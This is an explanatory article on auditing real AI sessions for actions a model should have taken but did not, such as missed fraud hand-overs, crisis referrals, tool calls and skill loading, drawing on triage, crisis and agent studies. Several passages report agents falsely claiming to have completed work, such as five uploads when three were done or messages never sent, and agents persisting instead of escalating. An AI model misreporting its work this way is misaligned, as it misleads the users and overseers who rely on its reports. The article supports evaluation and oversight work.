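# Auditing real AI sessions on a schedule to find actions the model should have taken but did not

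## What is a missed action, and what does an audit of real sessions do?

A missed action is something an AI model should have done while people were using it but did not. For example, a support assistant might answer a fraud report politely but never pass it to a person, or a research assistant might quote a figure from memory when it should have looked it up. Companies mostly learn of mistakes through visible trouble, such as a crash, an error message or an angry customer, and a missed action often produces none of these. In an audit of real sessions, reviewers look for missed actions by sampling stored conversations, finding the places where the model should have acted and counting how often it did. They repeat the audit on a schedule to see whether the count has changed.

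In a made-up example, a bank's support assistant handles 100,000 sessions a month. In 1,000 of them, a customer reports a charge they did not make, and the assistant should hand the case to the bank's fraud team. It does so in 700 sessions. In the other 300, it apologises and explains how card disputes work, but ends the session without handing over the case.

### The basic terms

A *session* is one continuous stretch of use of a deployed model. Examples include a customer's ten-minute chat with a bank's assistant and a six-hour run by a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision.

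The *trace* is the stored record of a session. It holds the messages, the tool calls (structured requests for other software to do something), their results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. For the bank, a trace might hold the customer's complaint, a request for recent transactions, the list of transactions and the assistant's reply. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, one recorded step is a single call to a model, which either generates a response or requests a tool call.

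A trace records what happened in the conversation, which can differ from what happened in the world. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the user the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

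An *expected action* is what the model should do when a stated condition holds. For example, it should hand a case to the fraud team when a customer reports a charge they did not make. The customer-support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) should pass a conversation to a human operator when the matter needs authority or servicing actions that the agent lacks, when the customer explicitly asks for an operator, or when a dispute stays unresolved, for example because the customer rejects the agent's explanation. A reviewer can easily spot an explicit request, but needs more judgement to decide whether a dispute is still unresolved.

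An *opportunity* is a point in a session where an expected action was due. A *miss* is an opportunity where the model did not take that action. For example, if the customer's fourth message is "I never bought anything in Lisbon", that message is an opportunity, and the assistant misses it by replying with a page about exchange rates.

The *miss rate* is misses divided by opportunities. The bank's is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Dividing the same 300 misses by all 100,000 sessions gives 0.3%, which looks negligible. Real measurements show the same effect. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a calculator and 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted the calculator as necessary if the model being tested got the problem wrong at least once in ten tries without it. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator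 for 578 problems and failed to use it on 140 of them, which is 3.5% of all the problems and 24% of the opportunities.

A *needless action* is the same action taken where it was not due, such as sending a customer who asked about opening hours to the fraud team. Counting only missed actions can mislead, because a model that always acts never misses one. Soni's *ToolFailBench* (2026), a staged test of 19 models, measured the two errors separately, using 750 tasks that required a tool and 250 that did not. GLM-4.7-Flash and Llama-3.1-70B skipped a needed tool about equally often, on 24.9% and 24.2% of the tasks that required one. On the tasks that required none, GLM-4.7-Flash made no needless calls, while Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 77.7%. A single model can also make both errors. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found both needless and missed calls in GPT-5.5, and Anthropic had to balance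 the same two errors when it tuned web search in Claude.ai.

A miss also differs from a wrongful action, though a single success score counts both as failures. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a staged study of email agents, separated the two and found that rewording requests in a formal style mainly produced omissions. The share of tasks in which the agent made no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase about as large as the entire fall in accuracy.

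A *silent failure* raises no error, alert or complaint that reaches someone able to act on it. The bank's customer thanks the assistant and logs off, and the fraud team never hears of the case. This definition is close to the one in *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of 22 incidents in one personal-assistant system, where a failure is silent if its error signal never reaches a human in actionable form. One component in that system fell back to a degraded mode for five days. It logged the change, but nobody read the entry, so the failure was silent even though it was recorded. Wu's incidents are mostly faults in the software around the model, and the study doesn't measure how often models omit actions.

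*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses a narrower definition of silent failure, which requires a tool call that appears to succeed, a result that falls short of the task, and no adequate disclosure of the shortfall. If the assistant never called the hand-over tool, most of the bank's 300 cases would fall outside that definition, so an audit of missed actions needs the wider definition.

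### What a model can leave out

The omissions that matter depend on the product, but most belong to one of these kinds.

- **A tool call.** The bank's procedure may require the assistant to freeze a card before ordering a new one. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested voice agents on simulated phone calls with a rule of this sort. When the caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, agents succeeded on 1 call in 33. The conversations stayed fluent, and graders could see the missing step only by reading them alongside the tool logs.
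- **A search.** The assistant quotes last year's overdraft fee from memory when the current price list is one query away.
- **Loading a skill.** A skill, as Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, define it, is a file containing a procedure for a class of tasks. The agent at first sees only the skill's name and description and must decide to open the rest. A bank could keep its disputed-charge procedure in such a file, where it does nothing until the assistant loads it.
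- **Escalation to a person.** This is the bank's 300 cases. In software work it takes the form of an agent that keeps trying after it has found that it cannot succeed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) put coding agents in front of persistent barriers. After gathering the evidence of a barrier, agents made 38.9 further tool calls on average, and only 20.3% stopped within ten steps. They persisted much less once the researchers gave them an explicit tool for escalating to a human, so part of the trouble was that the agents had no clear way to hand over.
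- **A warning.** A customer asks to move all their savings to a "safe account" that a caller has just told them about, and the assistant explains how to make the transfer without mentioning scams.
- **A clarifying question.** A customer with two standing orders writes "cancel it", and the assistant cancels one of them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists irreversible actions without confirmation among the failures of several models, and an auditor could file such a case either as a wrongful action or as a missed question. Questions can be needless too: *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) counts a question as unnecessary when the evidence in front of the agent already settles the matter.
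- **An admission that part of the task was not done.** *HINTBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads three files out of five and reports all five as uploaded. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) some agents claimed to have sent a message or completed a booking when the trace contained no such action. That makes two misses in one session, and the false report hides the missing action from the user.

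### Three causes that look alike

In all 300 of the bank's failures, the customer sees only that the fraud team never called. The failures may have three different causes, and fixing one will not fix the others.

**The model never attempted the action.** It may have failed to recognise that the action was due, or recognised it and still not acted. Cheng and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by training simple classifiers on models' internal activity to detect whether a model registered that it needed a tool. Most of the mismatches between need and action arose in the step from registering the need to making the call. The study tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and factual questions, and the classifiers worked less well on the factual ones. I would therefore not rely on this evidence for the much larger models that a bank would deploy.

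**The model attempted the action and the surrounding software lost it.** A model only produces text, so serving software has to turn the list of tools into text the model can read, then turn the model's output back into a structured call. Either step can fail. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running the model Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source serving program. A benchmark produced 1,286 successful tool calls on the model developer's own service but 218 on vLLM. Sometimes the model wrote a usable call, but an overly strict parser, the component that extracts calls from text, rejected it because of a slightly non-standard label. Most of the loss happened earlier, when the software left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that cue, the model continued in plain text.

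That earlier fault makes it hard to tell whether the model or its software is to blame. Anyone reading the raw output would find no tool call and blame the model, because the mistake is visible only in the prompt as the model received it. A model may also never see the tool. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), which covers a common standard for connecting models to tools, includes servers that fail to expose tools they should offer. Or the model may never run. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, found that the serving program Ollama refused tool requests for two model families. Their test software stored each refusal as an ordinary assistant message, so a simple count would have scored those models at 0% for tool use.

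NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls* advises engineers to capture the raw output, because the response alone doesn't show whether the model or the parser failed. Published categories can also hide why a call is missing. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) defines an "omitted tool call" as text from which no parser can extract a call, which covers both a model that declined to act and one that garbled the attempt.

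**The action ran and had no effect.** For example, the assistant calls the hand-over tool and the tool reports success, but the case goes to a queue that nobody checks. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) calls a tool failure "unsignalled" when the tool returns a success-like status but the content is empty, truncated or corrupted. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but faulty queries to 15 public research databases, and 11 accepted at least one without returning an error. Several ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, giving totals up to 691 times too large. Dip and colleagues list ignored updates as another type of silent failure but tested only requests for information, so the study gives no rate for hand-overs that fail this way.

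Models are poor at catching such failures themselves. In the staged trials of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated the situation as a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool reported an error, but 58.8% of the time when it returned a well-formed wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the real gap in detection is wider than the difference between the first two figures.

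An auditor can count omissions first and assign causes afterwards. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) counts an omission whenever a step was due and no valid execution followed. It then attributes each omission to an agent that declined, an agent that wrote a wrong reference, or controlling software that blocked a step it should have allowed.

### The audit cycle

Parts of the cycle are already ordinary practice. Anthropic advises teams to read a sample of transcripts every week and to turn failures into test cases. No published account appears to carry the whole cycle through for missed actions, so the evidence for it comes from studies of its parts. In order, the steps are these:

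1. **State the expected action.** Reviewers write down the condition and what the model should do when it holds. For the bank, a report of a charge the customer did not make calls for a hand-over to the fraud team.
2. **Sample.** They draw traces from the month's 100,000 sessions, either at random or with a cheap filter that marks sessions likely to contain an opportunity.
3. **Judge.** A person or a second model reads each trace and decides whether it contains an opportunity and whether the assistant took it.
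4. **Log.** Each confirmed miss goes into a running record, the *miss log*, with its context and suspected cause. Reviewers then group the entries that resemble one another.
5. **Build scenarios.** A group that keeps recurring becomes an *evaluation scenario*, a repeatable test with a fixed input and a stated criterion for passing. The bank's might open with a customer's message about an unknown charge and pass only if a case appears in the fraud team's queue.
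6. **Change the system.** Depending on the cause, engineers rewrite the assistant's instructions, repair the parser or fix the queue. They run the scenarios before release, including some in which a hand-over would be needless.
7. **Re-audit.** After the change, reviewers apply the same procedure to fresh sessions and compare the new miss rate with the old 30%.

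## How often do models fail to act when they should?

In staged tests, where researchers write the situations, models have failed to act in between none and nearly nine in ten of the cases where they should have. Both extremes come from one study of one product. The rate depends heavily on which situations the researchers chose, who decided that the model should act, and what counted as acting. Very few published figures come from ordinary use.

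### Medical emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported how often it told people with emergencies to go to hospital. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. With 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, they collected 960 responses.

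Three physicians set the correct urgency for each case on a four-step scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once. *Under-triage* means recommending a less urgent step than the correct one. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Those 64 responses come from four cases covering two conditions. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 28 of 32 responses when the patient had a severe asthma attack, and in 5 of 32 when the patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and it missed none of them in 128 responses. Across all six conditions, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. The asthma result is a serious weakness, but the 52% miss rate applies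 only to asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, not to emergencies in general.

In the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's answers often included the reason to act. It described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed only home care.

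The format of the test may explain part of the result. The prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, rely only on the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models in several formats. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the message in a patient's ordinary language but still required a letter, the figure was 21%. When the models could answer that message freely, it was 50%.

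Every free-text miss still advised the patient to see someone the same day, so the result for free conversation is not as bad as it appears. The scoring placed that advice in the "24 to 48 hours" step because it fell short of "emergency department now". Also, 60% of the free-text answers asked the patient to check or report something and made emergency care depend on the answer. A patient in a real conversation could reply, but the test ended after the model's first message.

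A test's format can also raise the measured miss rate. For an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues prepared themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in 25 of 25 when it could write freely. They did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show what its miss rate would be under a fairer format.

OpenAI similarly objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results in real use, because patients leave out symptoms that a physician writing a test case would include. Both effects are plausible, and neither study used real conversations, so nobody can yet say which is larger.

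Other triage tests have found lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* asked three chatbots about breathing problems. Of the 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 written cases and found 23 under-triaged emergencies. The chatbots rated their own confidence as high in all 23, and in 95.6% of all answers that included a rating, so an auditor could not have found these misses by looking for answers with low confidence ratings.

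### Crisis conversations

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the American suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts, with 16 variants of each. The banner appeared for four of the cases but in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

The banner's appearance did not follow the level of risk. Six cases described someone who had a method in mind, and only one of them triggered the banner. In one scenario, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when his message described only his symptoms and history, and in none when it also included normal blood-test results. The study recorded whether the banner appeared but not which part of the product controls it, so the fault could lie in the model or in the software around it.

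Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, ran a much larger test of how chatbots respond to users in crisis. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, three times each. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. For each conversation, a model drafted a checklist of what a good reply should contain, and the clinicians and counsellors heavily revised it. Three automated judges then marked each tested model's final reply against the checklist.

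The models fully recognised the crisis in 36,337 of the scored conversations. In 12,824 of those, or 35.3%, they left out at least one resource action on the clinicians' list, such as naming the crisis service that the situation called for. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst. When clinicians marked a subset of the replies, they found nearly the same overall rate as the automated judges.

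Rein and colleagues read a random 200 of the conversations with a missing action to check whether the model had offered any route to human help. In 18% of them the final reply offered none, and in 5.5% no reply in the conversation did. UA.News' *In 35% of test dialogues, chatbots did not direct people in crisis*, which summarises an article in TIME, describes the missing actions in more alarming terms, saying that the models recognised distress but offered no useful resources in about 35% of dialogues.

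Applying those shares to the 35.3% gives a rough estimate of how often the failures described in the press reports occur. In about 6% of the conversations where a model recognised the crisis, its final reply offered no route to human help. In about 2%, none of its replies did. The miss rate is therefore 35%, about 6% or about 2%, depending on whether the model was expected to do everything the clinicians listed, offer a route to help in its last reply, or offer one at any point.

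The 35.3% also excludes every conversation in which the model failed to recognise the crisis. This matters most for weak models. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the checklist items on recognising distress, so a rate that covers only recognised crises is a poor measure of how often it fails people in crisis.

DistressBench helps separate failures to act from harmful replies. The median model avoided moralising on 98.2% of the relevant criteria and harmful content on 94.5%, but it met 70.3% of the criteria on resources and only 46.0% of those on calming the situation. A test for harmful content alone would have passed most of these replies. Average scores stayed between 70% and 72% from planning through to action, so the models did no better when the user was closer to acting.

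Rein and colleagues tested whether the models were unable to do better. They showed 22 of the models their own incomplete replies, each beside a reply that met the missing criterion, and asked which was better to send. In 85% of the failures, weighted by importance, the model could apply the criterion correctly when told about it but did not prefer the reply that met it. When the missing item was a resource, the models argued in 39.4% of their explanations that leaving it out was right. Whether it was right is a clinical question, and a model's preference between two finished replies does not explain why it wrote the incomplete one. Still, the result suggests that many of these omissions come from a different standard for what a reply should include, which better recognition of distress would not fix.

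Other misses came from empty replies, which one model's service returned in 7.5% of conversations. Rein and colleagues attribute these to a safety filter, which blocked 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. As with the ChatGPT Health banner, the filter's activation did not match the level of danger.

Models may do worse in longer conversations. Models in DistressBench scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on those with one, though the longer conversations may simply have been harder. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The six models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation.

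In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families, published a test of a live product, ChatGPT for Teens. According to the L.A. Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, researchers posed as teenagers, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch, and had experts review the responses. Business Today reports that the chatbot failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the organisation considered necessary. The test also covered matters such as homework and age checks, so that rate is based on only some of the prompts.

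The testers also checked whether the product alerts parents, as it is meant to, when a teenager's conversations suggest danger. On new accounts, they talked for up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and the linked parent accounts received no alerts. Business Today reports that alerts came only on much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before it had finished activating parental controls. If so, the missing alerts may show only that the feature was not yet on. The older accounts do not resolve this, because they may have had working controls, or the product may need weeks of evidence before it sends an alert. Repeating the test on new accounts with the controls confirmed as active would distinguish these two explanations. The objection applies less to the missed referrals, because the chatbot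 makes those in its own replies.

### Skills that agents never open

The health tests cover single replies or short conversations. Agents that work longer have more chances to skip a step, such as opening a skill file.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. They gave all 83 to seven set-ups, each combining agent software with a model, and ran each set-up on 40 real security reviews containing 120 known flaws. They did not tell the agents to use skills. For comparison, they ran the same reviews without skills.

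| Agent software and model | Reviews in which it opened a skill | Different skills opened | Flaws found without skills | Flaws found with skills available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 40 | 27 | 79 | 97 |
| Antigravity, Gemini-3.5-Flash | 13 of 40 | 2 | 47 | 50 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 of 40 | 6 | 36 | 41 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 40 | 2 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Code, Opus-4.8 | 0 of 40 | 0 | 62 | 64 |
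| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 0 | 34 | 32 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 0 | 32 | 29 |

Whether an agent opens skills clearly depends on the model. The same Codex software opened skills in every review with GPT-5.5 and in none with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how capable the model is, but their results only partly fit that explanation. Claude Code with Opus-4.8 never opened a skill, even though it found more flaws without skills than any set-up except Codex with GPT-5.5.

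The zeros do not establish a miss rate of 100%, because nobody determined which skill the agent should have opened in each review. Every skill was about this kind of work, so at least one was probably relevant each time, but the agent may not always have needed it. The 56 skills that the best set-up left unopened should not be counted as 56 misses either, because many skills overlap, and 41 of the 83 cover the same well-known type of flaw.

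The flaw counts are only weak evidence that opening skills helped. Codex with GPT-5.5 improved by far the most, from 79 flaws found to 97. But OpenCode with GLM-5.1 found five more flaws while opening skills in only three reviews, and Claude Code with Opus-4.8 found two more without opening any. Either results vary by several flaws from run to run, or the skills' names and descriptions alone had some effect.

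Lee and colleagues designed *Skill Roulette* to repeat the same task many times, which would separate chance failures from habitual ones. They plan 20,400 trials across four kinds of agent software and two models, varying factors such as the wording of a skill's description and the number of other skills available. They have published the design but no results.

The researchers first check that each task really calls for its skill. They accept a task only if one reference set-up, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, opens the right skill in all 60 of 60 trials. If the true chance of opening it were 95%, a run of 60 successes would happen less than 5% of the time, so a task that passes very probably has a higher chance than that. If the rate drops in later trials, the drop is then more likely to come from whatever the researchers changed. The check also excludes any task where the reference set-up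 fails to open the skill more than very rarely.

Lee and colleagues also explain why modest miss rates matter in long tasks. If an agent must open four skills and has an independent 60% chance of opening each, it will open all four only 13% of the time.

### Assistants that must act without a request

Missed actions are hardest to notice when nobody asked for them. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a speech agent that sits in on meetings about a shared document. It should speak up when the group lacks or misstates a fact in the document, and stay quiet if the participants sort it out themselves.

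The researchers tested Jarvis on generated conversations about 180 research papers. They planted 24 events in each conversation and fixed the correct responses in advance. Jarvis stayed silent on 169 of 1,800 missing facts (9%) and 166 of 720 wrong claims (23%). When the group had already solved the problem, it correctly stayed silent 97% of the time. When it should have spoken, it made an off-target remark only 21 times, compared with the 335 times it stayed silent.

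Oh and colleagues used the system's logs to find out why it had stayed silent. In 155 cases, the component that follows the discussion had detected no problem. In 44, the system waited a turn to see whether the problem would persist and never came back to it. In 22, it treated the point as too similar to something it had already said. They conclude that none of these was a failure of comprehension, because Jarvis had the answer each time. That conclusion seems too generous for the 155 cases, since the system did not recognize that there was a problem to solve. The 44 cases were a side effect of a rule that gives people time to correct themselves.

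They then ran Jarvis in 14 live video meetings with 23 participants. The lead participant planted errors from a prepared list, but people also made mistakes and asked questions of their own. Jarvis acted on 52 of 84 planted errors, 19 of 32 spontaneous errors and 84 of 107 questions or admissions of not knowing. Excluding cases that participants resolved first, it missed 30% of the planted errors, 32% of the spontaneous ones and 18% of the questions or admissions.

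These rates are higher than the 23% and 9% from the generated conversations, though the comparison is rough. Some of the live questions had no answer in the document, some of the errors were hedged guesses, and the researchers had Jarvis wait for different lengths of time in different parts of the meeting. Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times but spoke only 134 times. Nine interventions lapsed because nobody called on its raised hand within a minute.

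A phone agent showed the opposite tendency. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models on simulated Android phones, with 64 tasks in which the user gave no instruction. The agent saw the time, the place, the screen and a log of the user's past behaviour, and had to act, ask permission or do nothing. For example, a user might usually order coffee on arriving at the office. Whether the agent should act depended on the user's profile, which it could not see.

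Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted in 70.8% of the cases that called for it, the highest rate of any model tested. Qwen3.5-397B acted in only 31.8%, but it was the best at holding back when no action was due. Chen and colleagues found that 60% of Claude's failures on these tasks were needless interventions and 20% were "false passivity", where the agent did nothing when it should have acted. Claude's success rates imply about 20 failures in all, so false passivity accounts for roughly four tasks.

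Jarvis mostly failed by staying silent and Claude mostly by interfering, so these tests do not show a general bias towards doing too little. Jarvis's designers built in several checks that could each keep it silent, and as a result it seldom interrupts but sometimes fails to speak when it should.

### Why these are not deployment rates

A miss rate depends on the mix of easy and hard opportunities, and the designer of a staged test chooses that mix. ChatGPT Health missed 88% of opportunities in the asthma cases, 16% in the diabetic ones and none in the textbook emergencies. If, of 100 real emergencies, 70 were like the textbook cases, 20 like the diabetic ones and 10 like the asthma ones, we would expect about 12 misses. If 70 were like the asthma cases and 10 like the textbook ones, with still 20 like the diabetic ones, we would expect about 64, even though the product's behavior had not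 changed.

The number of misses also depends on how often the model should act. At a 12% miss rate, a service with 100,000 sessions a month would miss 12 emergencies if one session in 1,000 contained one, and 120 if one in 100 did. Staged tests cannot measure how often these occasions arise in real use, because researchers create them. Every conversation in DistressBench involves a crisis, and every task in the smart-contract study had a skill written for it. Most real sessions call for neither a crisis line nor a skill, so they also give a model far more chances to act needlessly than these tests do.

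Opportunities to act may also be harder to recognise in real sessions than in tests. Test writers usually put the relevant facts in one clear message, while real users may mention them in passing or an hour into a conversation about something else. Rein and colleagues do not claim that DistressBench scores predict real-world harm. The live Jarvis meetings suggest that rates can rise when people speak for themselves, but this was a single small study in which everyone knew that some errors were planted. A different format could also lower the rate, for example by letting a patient answer the chatbot's question.

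Almost no miss rates from real sessions have been published. Common Sense Media tested a live product, but its testers chose what to say. OpenAI has released production figures on sensitive conversations, but the company produced the counts itself and they cover only one kind of conversation. For most missed actions in most products, there appears to be no public figure for the share of opportunities missed in ordinary use.

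Auditors can still use staged results to decide where to look. The operator of a health assistant could start with emergencies that worsen gradually and with messages that contain both normal test results and a dangerous statement. To learn how often its assistant misses them, the operator would have to count the opportunities to act in its own traces.

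## Why do missed actions go unnoticed, and what must be recorded to see them?

All the usual ways of finding a fault can fail to catch a missed action. It produces no event for monitoring software to detect, and the user often does not know that an action was due. The tests may not cover the case, and the model's final message may not mention the omission. A reviewer can then find the missed action only in the trace, provided the trace contains the right details.

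### Monitoring reacts to events

Missed actions can also go unnoticed in ordinary software that has no AI model. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the records system automatically suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid, for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman et al., 2016) traced the reminder's failure to November 2009, when the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 but nobody updated the rule, which still matched only code 40.

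The failure was hard to see because it developed slowly. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but no reminder was due until they had taken the drug for a year. The fault had no visible effect in the first year. After that, the daily number of reminders fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers found the fault by chance in February 2013, when he demonstrated the reminder and it did not appear for his test patients. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

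Wright and colleagues estimated how many reminders the fault had suppressed by fitting a trend to the daily counts from before and after the faulty period, allowing for weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 reminders during the fault, but the system produced 23,519. The missing 9,774 were 29% of the expected number. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same reminder can appear many times for one patient.

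The researchers then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts and found another failure. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had slowed and then stopped in 2009, and it resumed only in 2011. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank, so the rule could never be true. The system missed an estimated 176,708 reminders over 850 days.

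Faults that produced too many alerts were noticed much faster. After one software upgrade, the system showed wrong reminders for many patients, including a suggested mammogram for a two-month-old boy, and many users reported it immediately. Wright and colleagues concluded that users are less likely to report a missing alert than a wrong one. Four faults at one hospital are weak evidence for that, but their survey of chief medical information officers suggests that many hospitals depend on users' reports. Of the 29 officers who answered, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, and only 6 from reviewing performance reports. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list, so these figures may not represent hospitals in general.

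A review of alerts can have the same blind spot if it starts from the alerts that appeared. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined alerts that Mayo Clinic staff had seen and overridden in the first half of 2023. This is a sensible way to find alerts that annoy people, but the data could not include an alert that never appeared. Similarly, a bank that reviews only the cases its assistant handed to the fraud team will find needless hand-overs but not missing ones.

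### Users may not notice either

In cloud systems, a fault can harm one party while the party responsible for detecting it does not notice it. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) calls this *differential observability*. For example, a server may have one component that answers requests and another that sends a regular "heartbeat" to show that the server is running. If the first component is stuck and the second still works, the monitoring software classes the server as healthy while its users get no answer.

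Huang and colleagues saw this happen in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Some virtual machines had severe network problems, but their heartbeats reached the monitoring software by a different route, through the physical machine that hosted them. Recovery began only after a user reported the problem.

Missed actions only partly fit the idea of a gray failure. Huang and colleagues' definition requires at least one user to observe a problem, but a bank customer who reports a strange charge and receives a polite explanation may think the bank has dealt with it. If neither the user nor the monitoring detects a problem, Huang and colleagues do not count the situation as a failure. Many missed actions are like this, so an operator cannot rely on complaints or satisfaction surveys to find them.

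Wu applied the idea of differential observability to the personal-assistant system, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results through messaging apps. In each of the study's 22 incidents, all from April to June 2026, the system failed for a time while every automated indicator stayed normal. These silent periods lasted 13 hours to 60 days. In roughly 70% of cases, a person discovered the fault by reading what the assistant had sent and noticing, for example, that a summary looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived.

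In the 13-hour incident, the assistant stopped replying to its user even though each component worked as designed. It had saved notes in a file whose name the surrounding software reserved for a control signal. If that file contained any text, the software instructed the model to answer with a bare acknowledgement when nothing needed attention, and another component removed such acknowledgements before delivery.

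The 60-day incident was a failing backup to an external disk. The computer's operating system had blocked both the backup job and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. A user soon notices when replies stop, but may not think about a backup until they need it.

Another job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, so no log existed that could have revealed the problem. In other incidents, the user received what looked like finished work. Once, a software fault put error messages where the model expected notes, and the model wrote a confident analysis of an invented crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The user received the analysis as a routine update.

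Wu's figures come from one system on one computer. Wu and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran the system together and classified the incidents without independent annotators, and Claude drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. Wu warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The study included only incidents that someone had discovered, so it probably under-represents failures that leave no trace in the assistant's output.

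### Tests cover the cases their authors thought of

Wu's assistant had 4,286 unit tests, which check small parts of a program, and 827 automated checks of the whole system. Most of them passed throughout most of the incidents. In one case, the tests used a heading style that the real program never produced. All 12 passed, while the user received three messages instead of four.

Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the system-wide checks existing beforehand could have caught them. Those checks could not have fully caught any of the incidents and would have given a partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the cause lay in an area that no check had ever covered. Wu judged that the checks added after each incident would block future failures of the same kind at least halfway in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

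The zero partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents, because a problem the checks caught early would never have become a silent failure. The 87% is also the operators' own judgement. Still, the contrast is useful to an auditor. A test built from a known miss can stop that miss from returning, but someone has to read real sessions to find the kinds nobody has thought to test for.

A larger study, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), examined what agents leave out of code that passes its tests. The researchers gave seven agent programs 150 tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing known security flaws. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. The researchers discarded 20 runs that produced no valid output, leaving 1,030 traces.

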